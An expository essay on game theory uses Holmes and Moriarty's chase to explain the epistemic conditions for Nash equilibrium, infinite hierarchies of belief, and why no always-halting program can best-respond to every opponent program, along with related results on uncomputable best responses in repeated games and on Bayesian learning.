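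With three players, the higher levels of belief start to matter. Aumann and Brandenburger take a game of Matching Pennies between Rowena and Colin and add a third player, Matt, who chooses between a sure 2 and a bet that pays 3 if the pennies match and nothing if they don't. In the only equilibrium the pennies match half the time, so the bet is worth 1.5 and Matt takes the sure 2. They then construct a case in which Matt, given his information, thinks the pennies match with probability 3/4, although he still considers heads and tails equally likely for each penny. The bet is now worth 2.25 to him, so he takes it. All three players are rational and know one another's conjectures, and any two of them agree about the third. Their conjectures still don't form an equilibrium, because Matt believes the pennies are correlated, and in an equilibrium they would be independent.

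Adding further levels of knowledge doesn't fix this, because similar examples exist for any finite number of levels. Common knowledge of the conjectures does suffice if the players also have a common prior, which means that their probabilities differ only because their information differs. Common knowledge therefore has a role, but it concerns the conjectures rather than the game or the players' rationality.

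Knowing what someone else believes is a strong requirement. In Aumann and Brandenburger's example of how it could happen, a woman buying a car knows that the salesman has statistics on how customers bargain and knows what those statistics are, so she knows his conjecture about her. They don't want to make too much of this example, and it fits Holmes badly because no one has statistics on how he flees from Moriarty. They also note that players can reach an equilibrium by chance while knowing very little.

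Frahm disputes an even simpler claim of theirs, that rational players who know their own payoffs and each other's choices must be in equilibrium. The claim assumes that the others' choices stay fixed when a player considers changing his own. Frahm rejects this and assumes that each player knows what the others would choose for each choice he might make. This comes close to the foresight Morgenstern found contradictory. It also fits the chase poorly, because Moriarty cannot see where Holmes gets out, and Holmes has no reason to think that Moriarty's station would change with his own.

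### All levels of belief at once

If players don't know each other's conjectures, their rationality does very little to determine what they will do. The economist Eddie Dekel remarks in his *Discussion of "Foundations of game theory"* that few theorists seem to have realised, before two papers published in 1984, that common knowledge of rationality does not imply Nash equilibrium. Four possible states of mind, which game theorists call types, are enough to show this in the chase between Holmes and Moriarty.

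| Type | Goes to | Is certain that he faces |
|---|---|---|
| Confident Holmes | Canterbury | Trusting Moriarty |
| Trusting Moriarty | Dover | Bold Holmes |
| Bold Holmes | Dover | Wary Moriarty |
| Wary Moriarty | Canterbury | Confident Holmes |

Every type in the table makes a best response to what he expects. Each is therefore rational, believes that his opponent is rational, believes that his opponent believes him to be rational, and so on at every level. Doyle's story ends with the confident Holmes against the trusting Moriarty. Holmes is right about Moriarty, but Moriarty wrongly believes that Holmes expects him at Canterbury. Aumann and Brandenburger's conditions all hold except the requirement that each player know the other's conjecture.

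The four rows also contain infinitely many levels of belief. The confident Holmes believes that Moriarty will go to Dover. He believes that Moriarty believes that Holmes will go to Dover, and that Moriarty believes that Holmes believes that Moriarty will stop at Canterbury. We can continue this chain indefinitely by following the last column. Harsanyi introduced types in 1967–68 for players who are unsure of each other's payoffs. Brandenburger (2001) explains in *The Power of Paradox* that types work equally well for players who are unsure of each other's choices.

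Brandenburger's example shows that distant levels of belief can affect what people do. Ann can end a game at once and take $2. If she passes, Bob can take $4 and leave her $1, or pass as well. If he passes, Ann chooses either $4 for herself and $3 for Bob, or $3 for herself and $6 for Bob. If Bob expects her to take the $4, he should stop the game, so she should take her $2 at the start. In the example, both are rational and each believes that the other is, yet Ann passes. She believes that Bob thinks she is equally likely to take the $4 or the $3, though taking the $3 would be irrational, and that he will therefore pass. In fact Bob expects her to take the $4, so he ends the game and takes $4 himself.

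A table of types describes one possible situation. In 1985 the game theorists Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir constructed a set of types large enough for all of them. Let $S$ be what a player is uncertain about at the start, such as the other man's station, and let $\Delta(X)$ be the set of all probability distributions on a set $X$. A first-level belief is a distribution on $S$. A second-level belief is a distribution on $S$ and the other player's first-level beliefs together, and each further level adds the other's beliefs at the level below:

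$$X_0 = S, \qquad X_{n+1} = X_n \times \Delta(X_n).$$

The levels must fit together. If Holmes's first-level belief puts Moriarty at Dover with probability 0.6, then his second-level belief, which also covers what Moriarty thinks, must give Dover the same total. Mertens and Zamir proved that every infinite sequence of beliefs that fits together, and that takes the other player's beliefs to fit together too, amounts to a single distribution on $S$ and the other player's complete sequences. If $T$ is the set of all these sequences, then in the two-player case with the same $S$ for both,

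$$T \cong \Delta(S \times T),$$

where the sign ≅ means that the two sides match one to one. A type is thus a belief about the world and about the other player's type, with no higher level left over. The set $T$ is itself a fixed point, this time of an operation on sets.

Morgenstern's layers of knowledge had no highest layer from which someone could see all the others. This construction doesn't need one because it treats the whole sequence of layers as a single object, so the full regress can exist without contradiction. Perfect foresight required both men to be right about each other's stations, but $T$ doesn't require this. It includes every type in the table above, as well as the equilibrium Holmes, whose probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6 at every level. Aumann and Brandenburger accordingly regard belief systems as a language for describing players, not as advice to them. They add that a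 system containing a given sequence of beliefs is often uncountably infinite, which means that even an endless list couldn't include all its members.

There is also a limit to how much such a model can contain. Brandenburger's survey ends with a paradox similar to Russell's, which he developed with the logician H. Jerome Keisler. In it, Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong. Bob's assumption is his strongest belief, the one that implies all his others. The question is whether Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.

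- If she does, then what she takes Bob to assume is true. She can tell that it is true, because it concerns her own beliefs, so she doesn't believe that it is wrong.
- If she doesn't, then what she takes Bob to assume is false. She can tell that too, so she does believe that it is wrong.

Both answers lead to a contradiction, so Ann and Bob cannot be in this situation, even though we can describe it in a short sentence. Brandenburger and Keisler used this to prove that if the players reason in a language as rich as first-order logic, the standard logic of mathematics, no model has a type for every belief the language can express.

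Counting types shows why this doesn't contradict Mertens and Zamir. Suppose a belief is the set of opponent types a player considers possible. If Ann has 3 types, Bob needs 7, one for each non-empty set of them. Ann then needs 127, and infinite sets don't help, because any set has more subsets than members. Probability distributions assign probabilities only to well-behaved sets, and on the infinite spaces that Mertens and Zamir use, there are no more distributions than points. Their model can therefore include every probabilistic belief, but not everything Ann could say about Bob.

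### Finding an equilibrium and choosing among several

A standard way to solve a zero-sum game is to turn it into a linear programme, the problem of making a weighted sum as large or small as possible within linear limits. Theorem of the Day does this for a small game. Nash observed, in the note that Aldrich reproduces, that any two equilibria of a zero-sum game give each player the same expected payoff. In 1951 he added that a strategy from one equilibrium also forms an equilibrium with the opponent's strategy from another, so Holmes doesn't need to know which equilibrium Moriarty has in mind.

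Neither advantage carries over to games in general. Nash's example with a, b, α and β has two equilibria in pure strategies besides the mixed one. Playing a with α gives the players 1 and 2, and b with β gives them 2 and 1. If each player aims for the equilibrium he prefers, they end up at b and α, with −4 and −1. Nash mentions that empirical tests show a tendency towards a and α, but doesn't explain it. Perhaps people choose them because they risk only −1, whereas b and β risk −4. That would be a sensible reason, but it isn't part of the definition of equilibrium.

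The existence proof also doesn't show how to find an equilibrium. If we apply Nash's map to the 1944 chase, starting with each player choosing by a fair coin toss, Holmes's probability of going to Dover moves from 0.5 to 0.96 and then to 0.01, while the equilibrium is at 0.4. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that the map has a fixed point, but not that applying the map repeatedly will lead to it. To find the equilibrium of a simplified three-player poker game, Nash instead ruled out most of the possible moves by argument and solved equations for the four remaining probabilities. He warned that the work grows rather rapidly with the complexity of the game, and that analyzing much more complex games might be feasible only with approximate methods.

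Dekel asked how players could know which equilibrium is right if game theorists don't. The economist Kenneth Binmore, whose essay Dekel was discussing, wanted theorists to model players as computing machines and study how the machines choose. Dekel doubted that this would do better than psychological assumptions, because theorists would still have to decide by intuition which machines resemble people. But if the players are programs, mathematicians can settle by proof whether one of them could work out a best response to the other.

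## Why no program can best respond to every program

If Holmes could read the program that chooses Moriarty's station, he would have everything that determines the choice, including how it depends on Holmes. This is close to the foresight Morgenstern gave his demi-gods, except that Holmes still has to work out the choice from the program's text. No program that always halts can work out the choice correctly for every opponent.

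### Players that read each other's code

Suppose that Holmes and Moriarty each hand a program to a referee, who gives each program the text of the other. A program either prints a fraction from 0 to 1, which is the probability that its player goes on to Dover, or runs forever. The referee draws the two stations independently. The payoffs are those of the capture-or-escape game, so Holmes gets 1 for escape and −1 for capture. Let $h(m)$ be the number that Holmes's program $h$ prints after reading Moriarty's program $m$, and $m(h)$ the number that $m$ prints after reading $h$.

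As before, Holmes's best response is 1 if $m(h)$ is below one half, 0 if it is above, and any answer if it is exactly one half. The program $h$ best responds to $m$ if $h(m)$ is a best response to $m(h)$.

Rubinstein's *Modeling Bounded Rationality* (1998) uses a similar set-up, but its programs choose definite actions rather than probabilities. Rubinstein borrows an image from Binmore's *Modeling Rational Players* (1987), in which each player's type is written on his forehead. The types can't include every rule that assigns a choice to each possible opponent, because there are always more such rules than types. Programs avoid this problem because each is a finite text, and a single infinite list can contain them all.

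If Church's thesis is right, a limit on programs is also a limit on any Holmes who reasons by fixed rules. The thesis is that a Turing machine, an idealised computer with an endless tape, can carry out any calculation that follows fixed rules. Nobody can prove this, because the everyday idea of a calculation has no exact definition. As evidence for it, Rubinstein points out that the many definitions of computation mathematicians have proposed are all equivalent.

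### How a program can use its own code

The proof needs a Moriarty program that works out what Holmes will do on reading that same program. This looks impossible, because a text cannot contain a complete copy of itself and something else as well. The logician Stephen Kleene found a way round the difficulty in 1938. His recursion theorem says that for any computable recipe $F$ with two inputs, there is a program $e$ such that

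$$e(y) \simeq F(e, y)$$

for every input $y$. The sign ≃ means that both sides give the same answer or neither gives one. The program $e$ thus carries out the recipe with its own text as the first input. The proof takes three steps:

1. For any two-input program $u$, let $g(u)$ be the program "on input $y$, run $u$ on the pair $(u, y)$". To write $g(u)$, we only have to paste the text of $u$ into a fixed frame, and a program can do that.
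2. Let $v$ be the program that takes a pair $(u, y)$, writes out $g(u)$ and then computes $F(g(u), y)$.
3. Let $e$ be $g(v)$. On input $y$, $e$ runs $v$ on $(v, y)$, and $v$ computes $F(g(v), y)$, which is $F(e, y)$.

So $e$ contains the text of $v$ instead of its own text, which it rebuilds when needed. Rubinstein gives the example of a machine that prints C if its input is its own description and D otherwise. The machine's first command writes the text of its other commands on the tape. Those commands then check that the input ends with this text and that the input's first command quotes the same text.

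### The proof

Take any total Holmes program $h$. Let $m$ be the Moriarty program that ignores its input, runs $h$ on $m$, and prints 1 if $h(m)$ is at least one half and 0 otherwise. The recursion theorem guarantees that there is such a program. Since $h$ always halts, $m$ always halts too. There are two cases:

- If $h(m)$ is at least one half, $m$ sends Moriarty to Dover. Holmes's best response is 0, which would let him escape for certain. Instead Moriarty catches him with probability $h(m)$.
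- If $h(m)$ is below one half, $m$ sends Moriarty to Canterbury. Holmes's best response is 1, which would again let him escape for certain. Instead Moriarty catches him with probability $1 - h(m)$, which is more than one half.

In both cases $h$ fails to best respond to $m$. Since $h$ could be any total program, no total program best responds to every opponent. Tossing a coin doesn't help Holmes, because if $h(m)$ is one half, $m$ sends Moriarty to Dover and Holmes should have got out at Canterbury. The same argument with the roles swapped shows that no total Moriarty program best responds to every Holmes program.

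Because $m$ ignores its input, it sends Moriarty to the same station whoever he is chasing. If that station is Dover, a one-line Holmes program that prints 0 is a best response to $m$. So some Holmes program responds correctly to $m$, but $h$ doesn't, even though it has the complete text of $m$. The theorem rules out only a single total program that is right against every opponent. Holmes could also learn where $m$ goes by watching one journey, but repeated games have computability problems too. Nachbar and Zame study such games in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*.

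### Two programs that simulate each other

The obvious way to predict a program is to run it. Let $s$ be the Holmes program that reads $m$, runs $m$ on $s$, and prints 1 if the result is below one half and 0 otherwise. It can do this because there is a universal machine, a program that can run any other program from its text. If $m$ halts on $s$, as every total Moriarty program does, then $s$ also halts and its answer is a best response.

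Moriarty can also use a program of this kind. His program $r$ runs Holmes's program on $r$ and prints 1 if the result is at least one half and 0 otherwise. If Holmes uses $s$ against $r$, each run starts another and neither program prints anything, so the two men never act, like the equal reasoners in Morgenstern's 1928 story.

The program $r$ follows the same rule as $m$ in the proof, except that it runs whatever program it plays against instead of a fixed $h$. It therefore outguesses every total Holmes program. Rubinstein describes such a machine, which no opponent predicts correctly. Whenever an opponent's calculation about it stops, the machine also stops and does something other than what the opponent predicted. In the chase, this machine is a Moriarty who best responds. Holmes can't also be best responding, because Moriarty always chooses a definite station and no cell of the table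 has both men best responding.

In a particular case, Holmes could notice that he is about to enter an endless loop by comparing the text in front of him with the text of $r$, and toss a coin if they match. But $r$ would then run his program, get the output one half, and send Moriarty to Dover, so tossing the coin would be a mistake. In general, Holmes can't detect the loop. Suppose a program $d$ could tell of every program whether it halts when given $d$ as input. We could then write a program that runs $d$ on its own text, halts if $d$ predicts that it will run forever, and runs forever if $d$ predicts that it will halt, so $d$ would be wrong about this program.

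### Defaults and time limits

A program that never halts doesn't choose an action, so Rubinstein gives each player a default action for that case. Whether a program can best respond to every opponent depends on these defaults. Each player has such a program if the two defaults form a Nash equilibrium. Rubinstein's example is the Battle of the Sexes, in which two players want to choose the same option but disagree about which is better. If option b is the default for both, a program that runs its opponent and copies the result always best responds. When neither program halts, both players end up at b, where neither wants to switch.

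In the chase, a pair of fair coins can serve as defaults of this kind, though no pair of definite stations can. If $s$ and $r$ run forever and the referee tosses a coin for each man, each toss is a best response to the other. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because $s$ isn't total. But the referee has to know that the programs will never halt, and Turing showed that no program can always determine this. A later section describes reflective oracles and randomly stopped simulations, which remove the need for such a referee in different ways.

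Holmes, however, has only until the train reaches Canterbury. Suppose his program runs Moriarty's for at most $T$ steps, best responds if it gets an answer, and otherwise prints a default. This program is total, and it is right against every opponent that halts in time. By the theorem, some opponent outguesses it, and $r$ does so if it can run for a little longer than $T$ steps. Holmes's program runs out of time and prints its default, and $r$ responds to that default. A larger $T$ lets Holmes handle more opponents, but his program is still total, so the theorem still applies. Either his program may never answer, or some opponent can outguess it.

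If both men use time limits, the man with a sufficiently longer limit wins whenever the other's default is a particular station. If the limits are equal, both run out of time, because simulating the other program takes at least as many steps as running it. The men are then in equilibrium if both defaults are fair coin flips, but Moriarty catches Holmes if both defaults are Dover.

If Holmes defaults to tossing a fair coin, his average payoff is 0 against any Moriarty, while a best response to a Moriarty who goes to Dover with probability $q$ averages $|2q - 1|$. He therefore loses at most 1 point by tossing the coin, the difference between escaping half the time and escaping for certain. No total program has a smaller worst-case loss, because in the proof $h$ averages 0 or less when a best response would average 1. But a program that simulates its opponent for up to $T$ steps, and tosses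 the coin only if the simulation hasn't finished, has the same worst case and loses nothing against opponents it can predict in time.

With the payoffs von Neumann and Morgenstern used in 1944, it also matters which loss Holmes wants to limit. The table shows how many points he falls short of a best response.

| Holmes's probability of Dover | Against a Moriarty at Dover | Against a Moriarty at Canterbury |
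|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 40 | 90 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 75 |
| 0.6 | 60 | 60 |

The equilibrium probability of 0.4 gives Holmes the best guaranteed average payoff, but 0.6 minimizes his largest shortfall. If we raise the threshold in $m$ from one half to 0.6, the proof shows that no total program can guarantee a shortfall below 60. So 0.6 can be a sensible default even though it isn't the equilibrium strategy.

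Rubinstein doubts that the lack of an always-rational program does much to justify studying bounded rationality. He thinks the interesting difficulties come from simpler limits on time, machine size and the ability to compute and observe. In the chase, a real Holmes would run out of time even against many programs that eventually halt.

### Koppl and Rosser's proof and Postrel's objection

Koppl and Rosser published an earlier proof for this game in 2002, in *All That I Have to Say Has Already Crossed Your Mind*. They suppose that a machine $h$ best responds to every opponent, and use it to build a machine $k$ that answers each opponent $j$ exactly as $h$ would. The second step of the proof requires the copied answer to also be a best response when $k$ plays $j$. But $j$ reads its opponent's code, so it may play differently against $k$ than against $h$.

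For example, let $j$ send Moriarty to Dover if the text it reads is $h$, and to Canterbury otherwise. Against $j$, $h$ correctly gets out at Canterbury. If $k$ copies that answer, it meets Moriarty there, because $j$ has read $k$ instead of $h$. The step fails for opponents that treat $h$ and $k$ differently, and the proof must cover all opponents. The result still holds, because the recursion-theorem proof doesn't use a copy but has $m$ run $h$ on $m$ and respond to $h$ itself.

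Postrel raised a different objection in the comments on *Computable Entrepreneurship* (Langlois, 2009), a blog post about a talk by Koppl. Postrel argued that a best response takes the other player's choice as given, so a player doesn't have to guess what his opponent will do. He only has to state what he would do for each possible choice, which Postrel considered trivial in this game.

Postrel is right about that task, since a program that receives the fraction $q$ only has to compare it with one half. The theorem concerns a program that receives Moriarty's code instead and must determine $q$ from it before making the comparison. Koppl made a related distinction in his last reply between a best reply, a best-reply function and a best-reply strategy.

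Koppl's informal explanation, which appeals to a player's indifference when his opponent tosses a fair coin, is less helpful. Postrel answered that game theorists had known about this indifference since the 1950s and that it has nothing to do with computability. Koppl largely agreed but said it helped convey the intuition behind the proof. In the recursion-theorem proof, however, Holmes is never indifferent. Moriarty always goes to a definite station, so Holmes has exactly one best response, and his program still fails to output it.

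Postrel also objected that the argument relied on constructivism, a philosophy of mathematics that accepts an object's existence only if someone can say how to construct it. Koppl replied that the philosophy isn't at issue, because accepting a proof that an equilibrium exists doesn't enable anyone to compute it. The recursion-theorem proof doesn't need constructivism either, since a mathematician who believes that every program either halts or doesn't can accept each step.

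Koppl quoted the economist Kislaya Prasad's remark that best responses may be uncomputable even in games with computable equilibria. *The rationality/computability trade-off in finite games* (Prasad, 2009) studies the computability of equilibria when players have finitely many strategies. Even Postrel's task can be uncomputable, for example if Holmes receives $q$ as a series of ever closer approximations instead of a fraction. If every approximation so far is 0.5, the true value could still be slightly above or below one half. Holmes's program must commit after finitely many approximations, so it may favour the wrong station. But if $q$ is within 0.001 of one half, the mistake loses him at most 0.004 points. The problem with reading Moriarty's code is much more serious, because Holmes can lose a full point or more.

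### Other impossibility results

Uncomputable strategies entered game theory long before programs that read each other. In 1957 the mathematician Michael Rabin showed that some games have a sure winner but, in words that Rubinstein quotes, "no effectively computable winning strategy." A game built on Turing's halting problem shows how this can happen:

1. The first player names a program and an input.
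2. The second player names a number $n$.
3. The first player names a number $t$. He wins if the program halts after more than $n$ steps but no more than $t$. Otherwise the second player wins.

Anyone can check the result by running the program for $t$ steps. The second player can always win by choosing an $n$ at least as large as the number of steps the program takes, or any $n$ if it never halts. But no program can always find such an $n$, because we could then solve the halting problem by running the first player's program for $n$ steps and checking whether it had halted. The game involves no regress of mutual prediction, because both players see every earlier move and a good $n$ wins whatever the first player is thinking. The game is hard because of its rules, while the chase has simple rules and is hard because of the opponent.

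For Binmore, the problem comes from the opponent, because his players are Turing machines that try to simulate each other's reasoning. He concluded from the resulting regress that perfect rationality is unattainable. The second part of *Modeling Rational Players* (Binmore 1988) studies what it takes to treat rational players as computing machines. The regress alone wouldn't justify Binmore's conclusion, since a program might find a best response without simulating its opponent. Rubinstein also raises this possibility for a program that has its opponent's code. The recursion-theorem proof covers such programs too, because it applies to every total program, however it reaches its answer.

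Markose (2003), in *Novelty And Surprises In Complex Adaptive System (CAS) Dynamics*, credits Binmore with connecting such games to Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that a consistent system of arithmetic must leave some statements undecided. Gödel's proof uses a statement that refers to itself, much as the liar's "this sentence is false" does. Markose calls a hostile player a Liar, who can be sure of falsifying a prediction only if he can compute it. Likewise, the program $r$ can outguess Holmes only if Holmes's program halts. Markose also argues that the best response to a hostile opponent can be to innovate, using actions that weren't previously available. The chase doesn't support this claim, because it has only two stations, and when two simulating programs meet, they don't choose either one.

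In *Some notes on Church's thesis and the theory of games*, Anderlini (1990) studies games played by Turing machines that have all the relevant information about the game. He proves that no machine always plays the correct strategy given its opponent's choice. He extends the result to machines that optimise in the economic sense, so it doesn't depend on including foolish or perverse opponents. He also connects it to another limit, that no machine can always decide whether a player is rational.

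### Canning's restricted opponents

Canning (1992), in *Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium*, studies two players who use computable algorithms that are common knowledge. He shows that a player can act rationally when restricted to a natural class of solvable games and to opponents whose own algorithms are rational. The outcome is then a Nash equilibrium.

One of Rubinstein's examples shows how much a restriction on opponents can achieve. The row player's payoff comes first.

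| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Middle | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, 2 | 2, 0 |

The column player does better with Left than with Right whichever row his opponent chooses. Yet if the defaults are Middle and Right, no row program best responds to every column program. For any row program, Rubinstein constructs a column program that predicts its choice and answers Top with Right and Bottom with Left. The row player would have done better with Bottom against Right, and with Top against Left. But this column program earns 2 instead of 3 when it answers Top with Right. If the row player knows that his opponent never takes the lower payoff, he can be sure of Left, and a one-line program that plays Top is a best response.

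Ruling out irrational opponents doesn't work so easily in the chase. The program $r$ best responds to every Holmes program that halts, so it counts as rational against all of them, and it still outguesses them. If Holmes tosses a coin, Moriarty is indifferent, and $r$ goes to Dover. For Holmes to have a best response, we also have to restrict what Moriarty does when he is indifferent. If Holmes faces only programs that answer a coin with a coin, he best responds to all of them by always printing one half. If he faces only programs that always go to Dover, he should always print 0 instead of one half.

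Canning proves a general version of this. A domain here is a set of games and opposing algorithms. Rational play is possible on many domains, but each one needs its own solution algorithm, and no single algorithm is rational on all of them. A player who chooses an algorithm therefore makes an assumption about which opponents they will face.

The two players' assumptions must also be compatible. If Holmes knows that Moriarty's program is total, he can use the simulating program $s$, which then always halts with a best response. But $s$ isn't total, so Moriarty cannot rely on the same assumption about Holmes. If each man assumes that the other's program is total and simulates it, both assumptions are false and neither program halts. Canning's condition that the opponents also be rational is one way to make the assumptions compatible.

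Holmes can't always check such an assumption by reading Moriarty's code. No program can always decide whether another program is total, and Anderlini showed that no machine can always decide whether a player is rational. So to use an algorithm designed for a particular domain, Holmes may need to know something about Moriarty that he can't work out from the code.

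## Repeated games: uncomputable best responses and the limits of learning to predict

In the one-shot proof, a one-line program is a best response to the opponent that defeats Holmes, and Holmes's difficulty is finding it. In a repeated game, a player can use a program that has no computable best response, so the other player cannot compute one even if he knows that program completely. But repeated play also leaves a record of past choices, from which he might learn to predict his opponent without reading any code.

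In a repeated game, the players play the same game every day, and each sees what the other did on earlier days. A strategy is a rule that gives a choice for every possible history of play. Ten days of the chase have over a million possible histories, and endless play has infinitely many. A strategy is computable if one program can read any history and print the next choice. If the number of days is fixed, every strategy is a finite table that a program could contain, so uncomputable strategies appear only when play has no fixed end.

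Theorists have two main ways of turning an endless series of daily payoffs $u_1, u_2, \dots$ into a single number. The limit-of-means payoff is the long-run average,

$$\liminf_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_t,$$

where the "lim inf" means that if the average keeps swinging, we take the lowest level to which it keeps returning. Any finite number of days makes no difference to it. The discounted payoff gives each day a weight $\delta$ times that of the day before, with $\delta$ between 0 and 1:

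$$(1-\delta)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\delta^{\,t-1}u_t.$$

A player with a small $\delta$ is impatient. The factor $1-\delta$ keeps the scale the same, so 3 points every day are worth 3 in both cases.

### Tests that no program can pass

In 1994 Vicki Knoblauch proved that in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with limit-of-means payoffs, some computable strategy has best responses, but none that are computable. The construction below follows *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies* (Dargaj and Simonsen, 2020), which simplifies and extends her result. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In each pair of payoffs, Ann's comes first.

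| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Ann defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Number all programs 1, 2, 3 and so on. Call program $n$ a zero-printer if it halts on the input $n$ and prints 0, and an other-printer if it halts on $n$ and prints anything else. No total program (one that halts on every input) prints 1 when given the number of any zero-printer and 0 when given the number of any other-printer. Suppose program $k$ did. It is total, so it halts on the input $k$. If it prints 0, it is a zero-printer and should have printed 1. If it prints anything else, it is an other-printer and should have printed 0.

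Bob builds this fact into his strategy:

1. Days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on are test days. On day $2^n$, Ann should cooperate if program $n$ is a zero-printer and defect if it is an other-printer. If it is neither, Bob accepts both answers.
2. Every day, Bob checks Ann's past answers by running the programs concerned on their own numbers. On day $T$ he runs them for at most $T$ steps, so he always finishes.
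3. Bob cooperates until he finds a wrong answer or Ann defects on an ordinary day. After that he defects forever.

If Ann answers every test correctly and cooperates on ordinary days, her long-run average is 3. The test days don't affect it, since only 19 of them fall in the first million days. If she fails once, Bob eventually finds out, and her average is at most 1. Her best responses are therefore exactly the strategies that never fail. Such strategies exist, because every program either is an other-printer or isn't, and Ann could defect on the correct test days. But no program can play one of these strategies. If one could, we could write another program that reads $n$, plays Ann's program against Bob's up to day $2^n$, and prints 1 if Ann cooperates that day and 0 if she defects. This second program would separate the zero-printers from the other-printers, which no total program can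 do. So every program Ann could use averages at most 1, even though a strategy that averages 3 exists.

The tests have to use this pair of sets. If Bob asked whether program $n$ halts, Ann could always say yes without being caught, because Bob can't find out in finite time that a program runs forever. With zero-printers and other-printers, Bob eventually discovers every mistake that matters.

Bob doesn't read Ann's code or try to predict her, so this game has no regress of mutual prediction. Like Rabin's game, it shows that the right move can depend on a question no program can settle. Knoblauch's strategy was not known to be part of a Nash equilibrium, but Bob's is part of one if Ann answers correctly and switches to permanent defection if he departs from his strategy. But Bob doesn't need to ask such questions. He would average the same 3 points if he dropped the tests and defected forever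 once Ann defected, and a simple program for Ann is a best response to that strategy.

Nachbar and Zame proved a similar theorem for discounted payoffs in 1996, for a large class of games that includes the Prisoner's Dilemma. They started with finite automata, which are machines with a fixed amount of memory. Every strategy that an automaton can play has a best response that another automaton can play. There may be no automaton that can find this response, but a Turing machine always can. If the players are Turing machines, however, some of their strategies have no best response that a Turing machine can play. Best responses can be hard to compute even when players have short memories. Zhu and Lin (2026) discuss this difficulty in *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games*, for an opponent who mixes several constant-memory strategies.

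Discounting makes it harder to design the tests, because the punishment may come too late to matter. Suppose $\delta$ is 0.9 and the right answer is to cooperate. Ann gains 2 points by defecting, and if Bob needs 22 days or more to discover the mistake, her later losses are worth less than the gain. Discounting also limits what the theorem means in practice. A program can contain a list of the choices that a best response makes in the first 100 days. Whatever it does afterwards, it loses at most $5 \times 0.9^{100}$, or about 0.0001 points. So with discounted payoffs, some program always comes as close to a best response as we like, though we may not know which program it is. Limit-of-means payoffs give no such guarantee. Lance Fortnow and Duke Whang showed in 1994 that the gap between programs and best responses can persist even when Bob's program runs in polynomial time.

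### Which games have uncomputable best responses

For limit-of-means payoffs, Dargaj and Simonsen found a condition that is both necessary and sufficient. They call a game trivial for Ann if she can reach the highest payoff she has anywhere in the table whatever Bob does, provided that she knows his choice. In symbols,

$$\max_{a,b} u(a,b) = \min_{b}\max_{a} u(a,b),$$

where $a$ is Ann's action, $b$ is Bob's and $u$ is her payoff. The right-hand side is her minmax payoff, the lowest amount to which Bob can hold her. In a trivial game, every computable strategy of Bob's has a computable best response, because Ann can run his program on the history so far and choose the best reply to its next move. She has no reason to think further ahead, since Bob can neither reward nor punish her. If the game isn't trivial and Ann has at least two actions, Bob can test her as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where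 her highest payoff is 5 and her minmax payoff is 1.

In every such game, Bob also has a computable strategy with no best response of any kind. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, he defects until Ann first defects. If she first defects on day $t$, he then cooperates on $t$ days out of every $t+1$. If she keeps defecting, her average is $(1+5t)/(t+1)$, which is 3 for $t=1$ and 4.6 for $t=9$. Her average increases the longer she waits to defect, but it is 0 if she never does.

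The condition for Bob's uncomputable tests to be part of a Nash equilibrium is stronger. The repeated game must have an equilibrium in which Ann averages more than her minmax payoff. Requiring the strategies to be in equilibrium after every history doesn't change the condition. Both conditions can be checked quickly from the table of payoffs. Besides the Prisoner's Dilemma, Dargaj and Simonsen discuss Rock-Paper-Scissors, Stag Hunt (two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare each alone) and Deadlock, in which both players prefer mutual defection to mutual cooperation. The entries for the chase follow from their conditions.

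| Game | Player's minmax payoff | Can the other's strategy have only uncomputable best responses? | Also in equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Stag Hunt | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Deadlock | 2 | Yes | No |
| 1944 chase, for Holmes | 0 | Yes | No |
| Capture-or-escape chase | 1 | No | No |
| Rock-Paper-Scissors | 1 | No | No |

The two versions of the chase differ because Holmes's two escapes are worth the same in only one of them. On the 1944 payoffs, Moriarty could reward Holmes by stopping at Canterbury every day, letting him escape through Dover, and punish him by going to Dover. But Moriarty would lose 50 points a day by rewarding Holmes this way, so the tests can't be part of an equilibrium.

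Dargaj and Simonsen's players can't randomise. If Moriarty can toss coins, he can reward Holmes by going to Dover every day, which gives Holmes an average payoff of 1, and punish him by choosing with a fair coin each day, which cuts the average to 0. This reward and punishment are enough for Moriarty to set uncomputable tests in the capture-or-escape game too. In 2020, Dargaj and Simonsen had only sufficient conditions for discounted payoffs.

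### Learning from the record of play

Ann knew Bob's program in advance, but Holmes is more likely to know only where Moriarty went on earlier days and has to form beliefs about the rest. A Bayesian player starts with a prior belief, which assigns probabilities to the strategies his opponent might be using, and updates it by the rules of probability as he watches his opponent play.

In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that such players learn to predict each other if their priors contain a grain of truth, meaning that each gives positive probability, however small, to the strategy the other is using. If both also best respond to their beliefs, their play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

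A grain of truth limits how often Holmes can forecast badly. Suppose Moriarty's strategy involves no chance, and Holmes's prior gives it a probability of 0.001. However long they play, the prior must then give the actual sequence of stations a probability of at least 0.001. That probability is the product of the probabilities Holmes gave each day to the station Moriarty chose, so it falls by at least half whenever Holmes gave that station a probability of one half or less. This can happen at most nine times, because $2^{-10}$ is less than 0.001.

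A player can also learn without a grain of truth in this strict sense. Suppose that Moriarty goes to Dover with a fixed probability $q$ every day and that Holmes starts by treating all values of $q$ as equally likely, so he gives any single value, such as 0.6, a probability of zero. After $k$ trips to Dover in $n$ days, Holmes's forecast probability of a trip the next day is $(k+1)/(n+2)$, which still approaches the true $q$ as $n$ grows. After 600 trips in 1,000 days, it is 0.5998.

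Koppl and Rosser's second argument depends on a failure of Bayesian learning. They use an example published in 1986 by the statisticians Persi Diaconis and David Freedman, in which someone estimates the centre of a symmetric distribution without knowing its shape. His prior doesn't rule out the truth, yet his estimates can fail to settle on the true centre however much data he collects.

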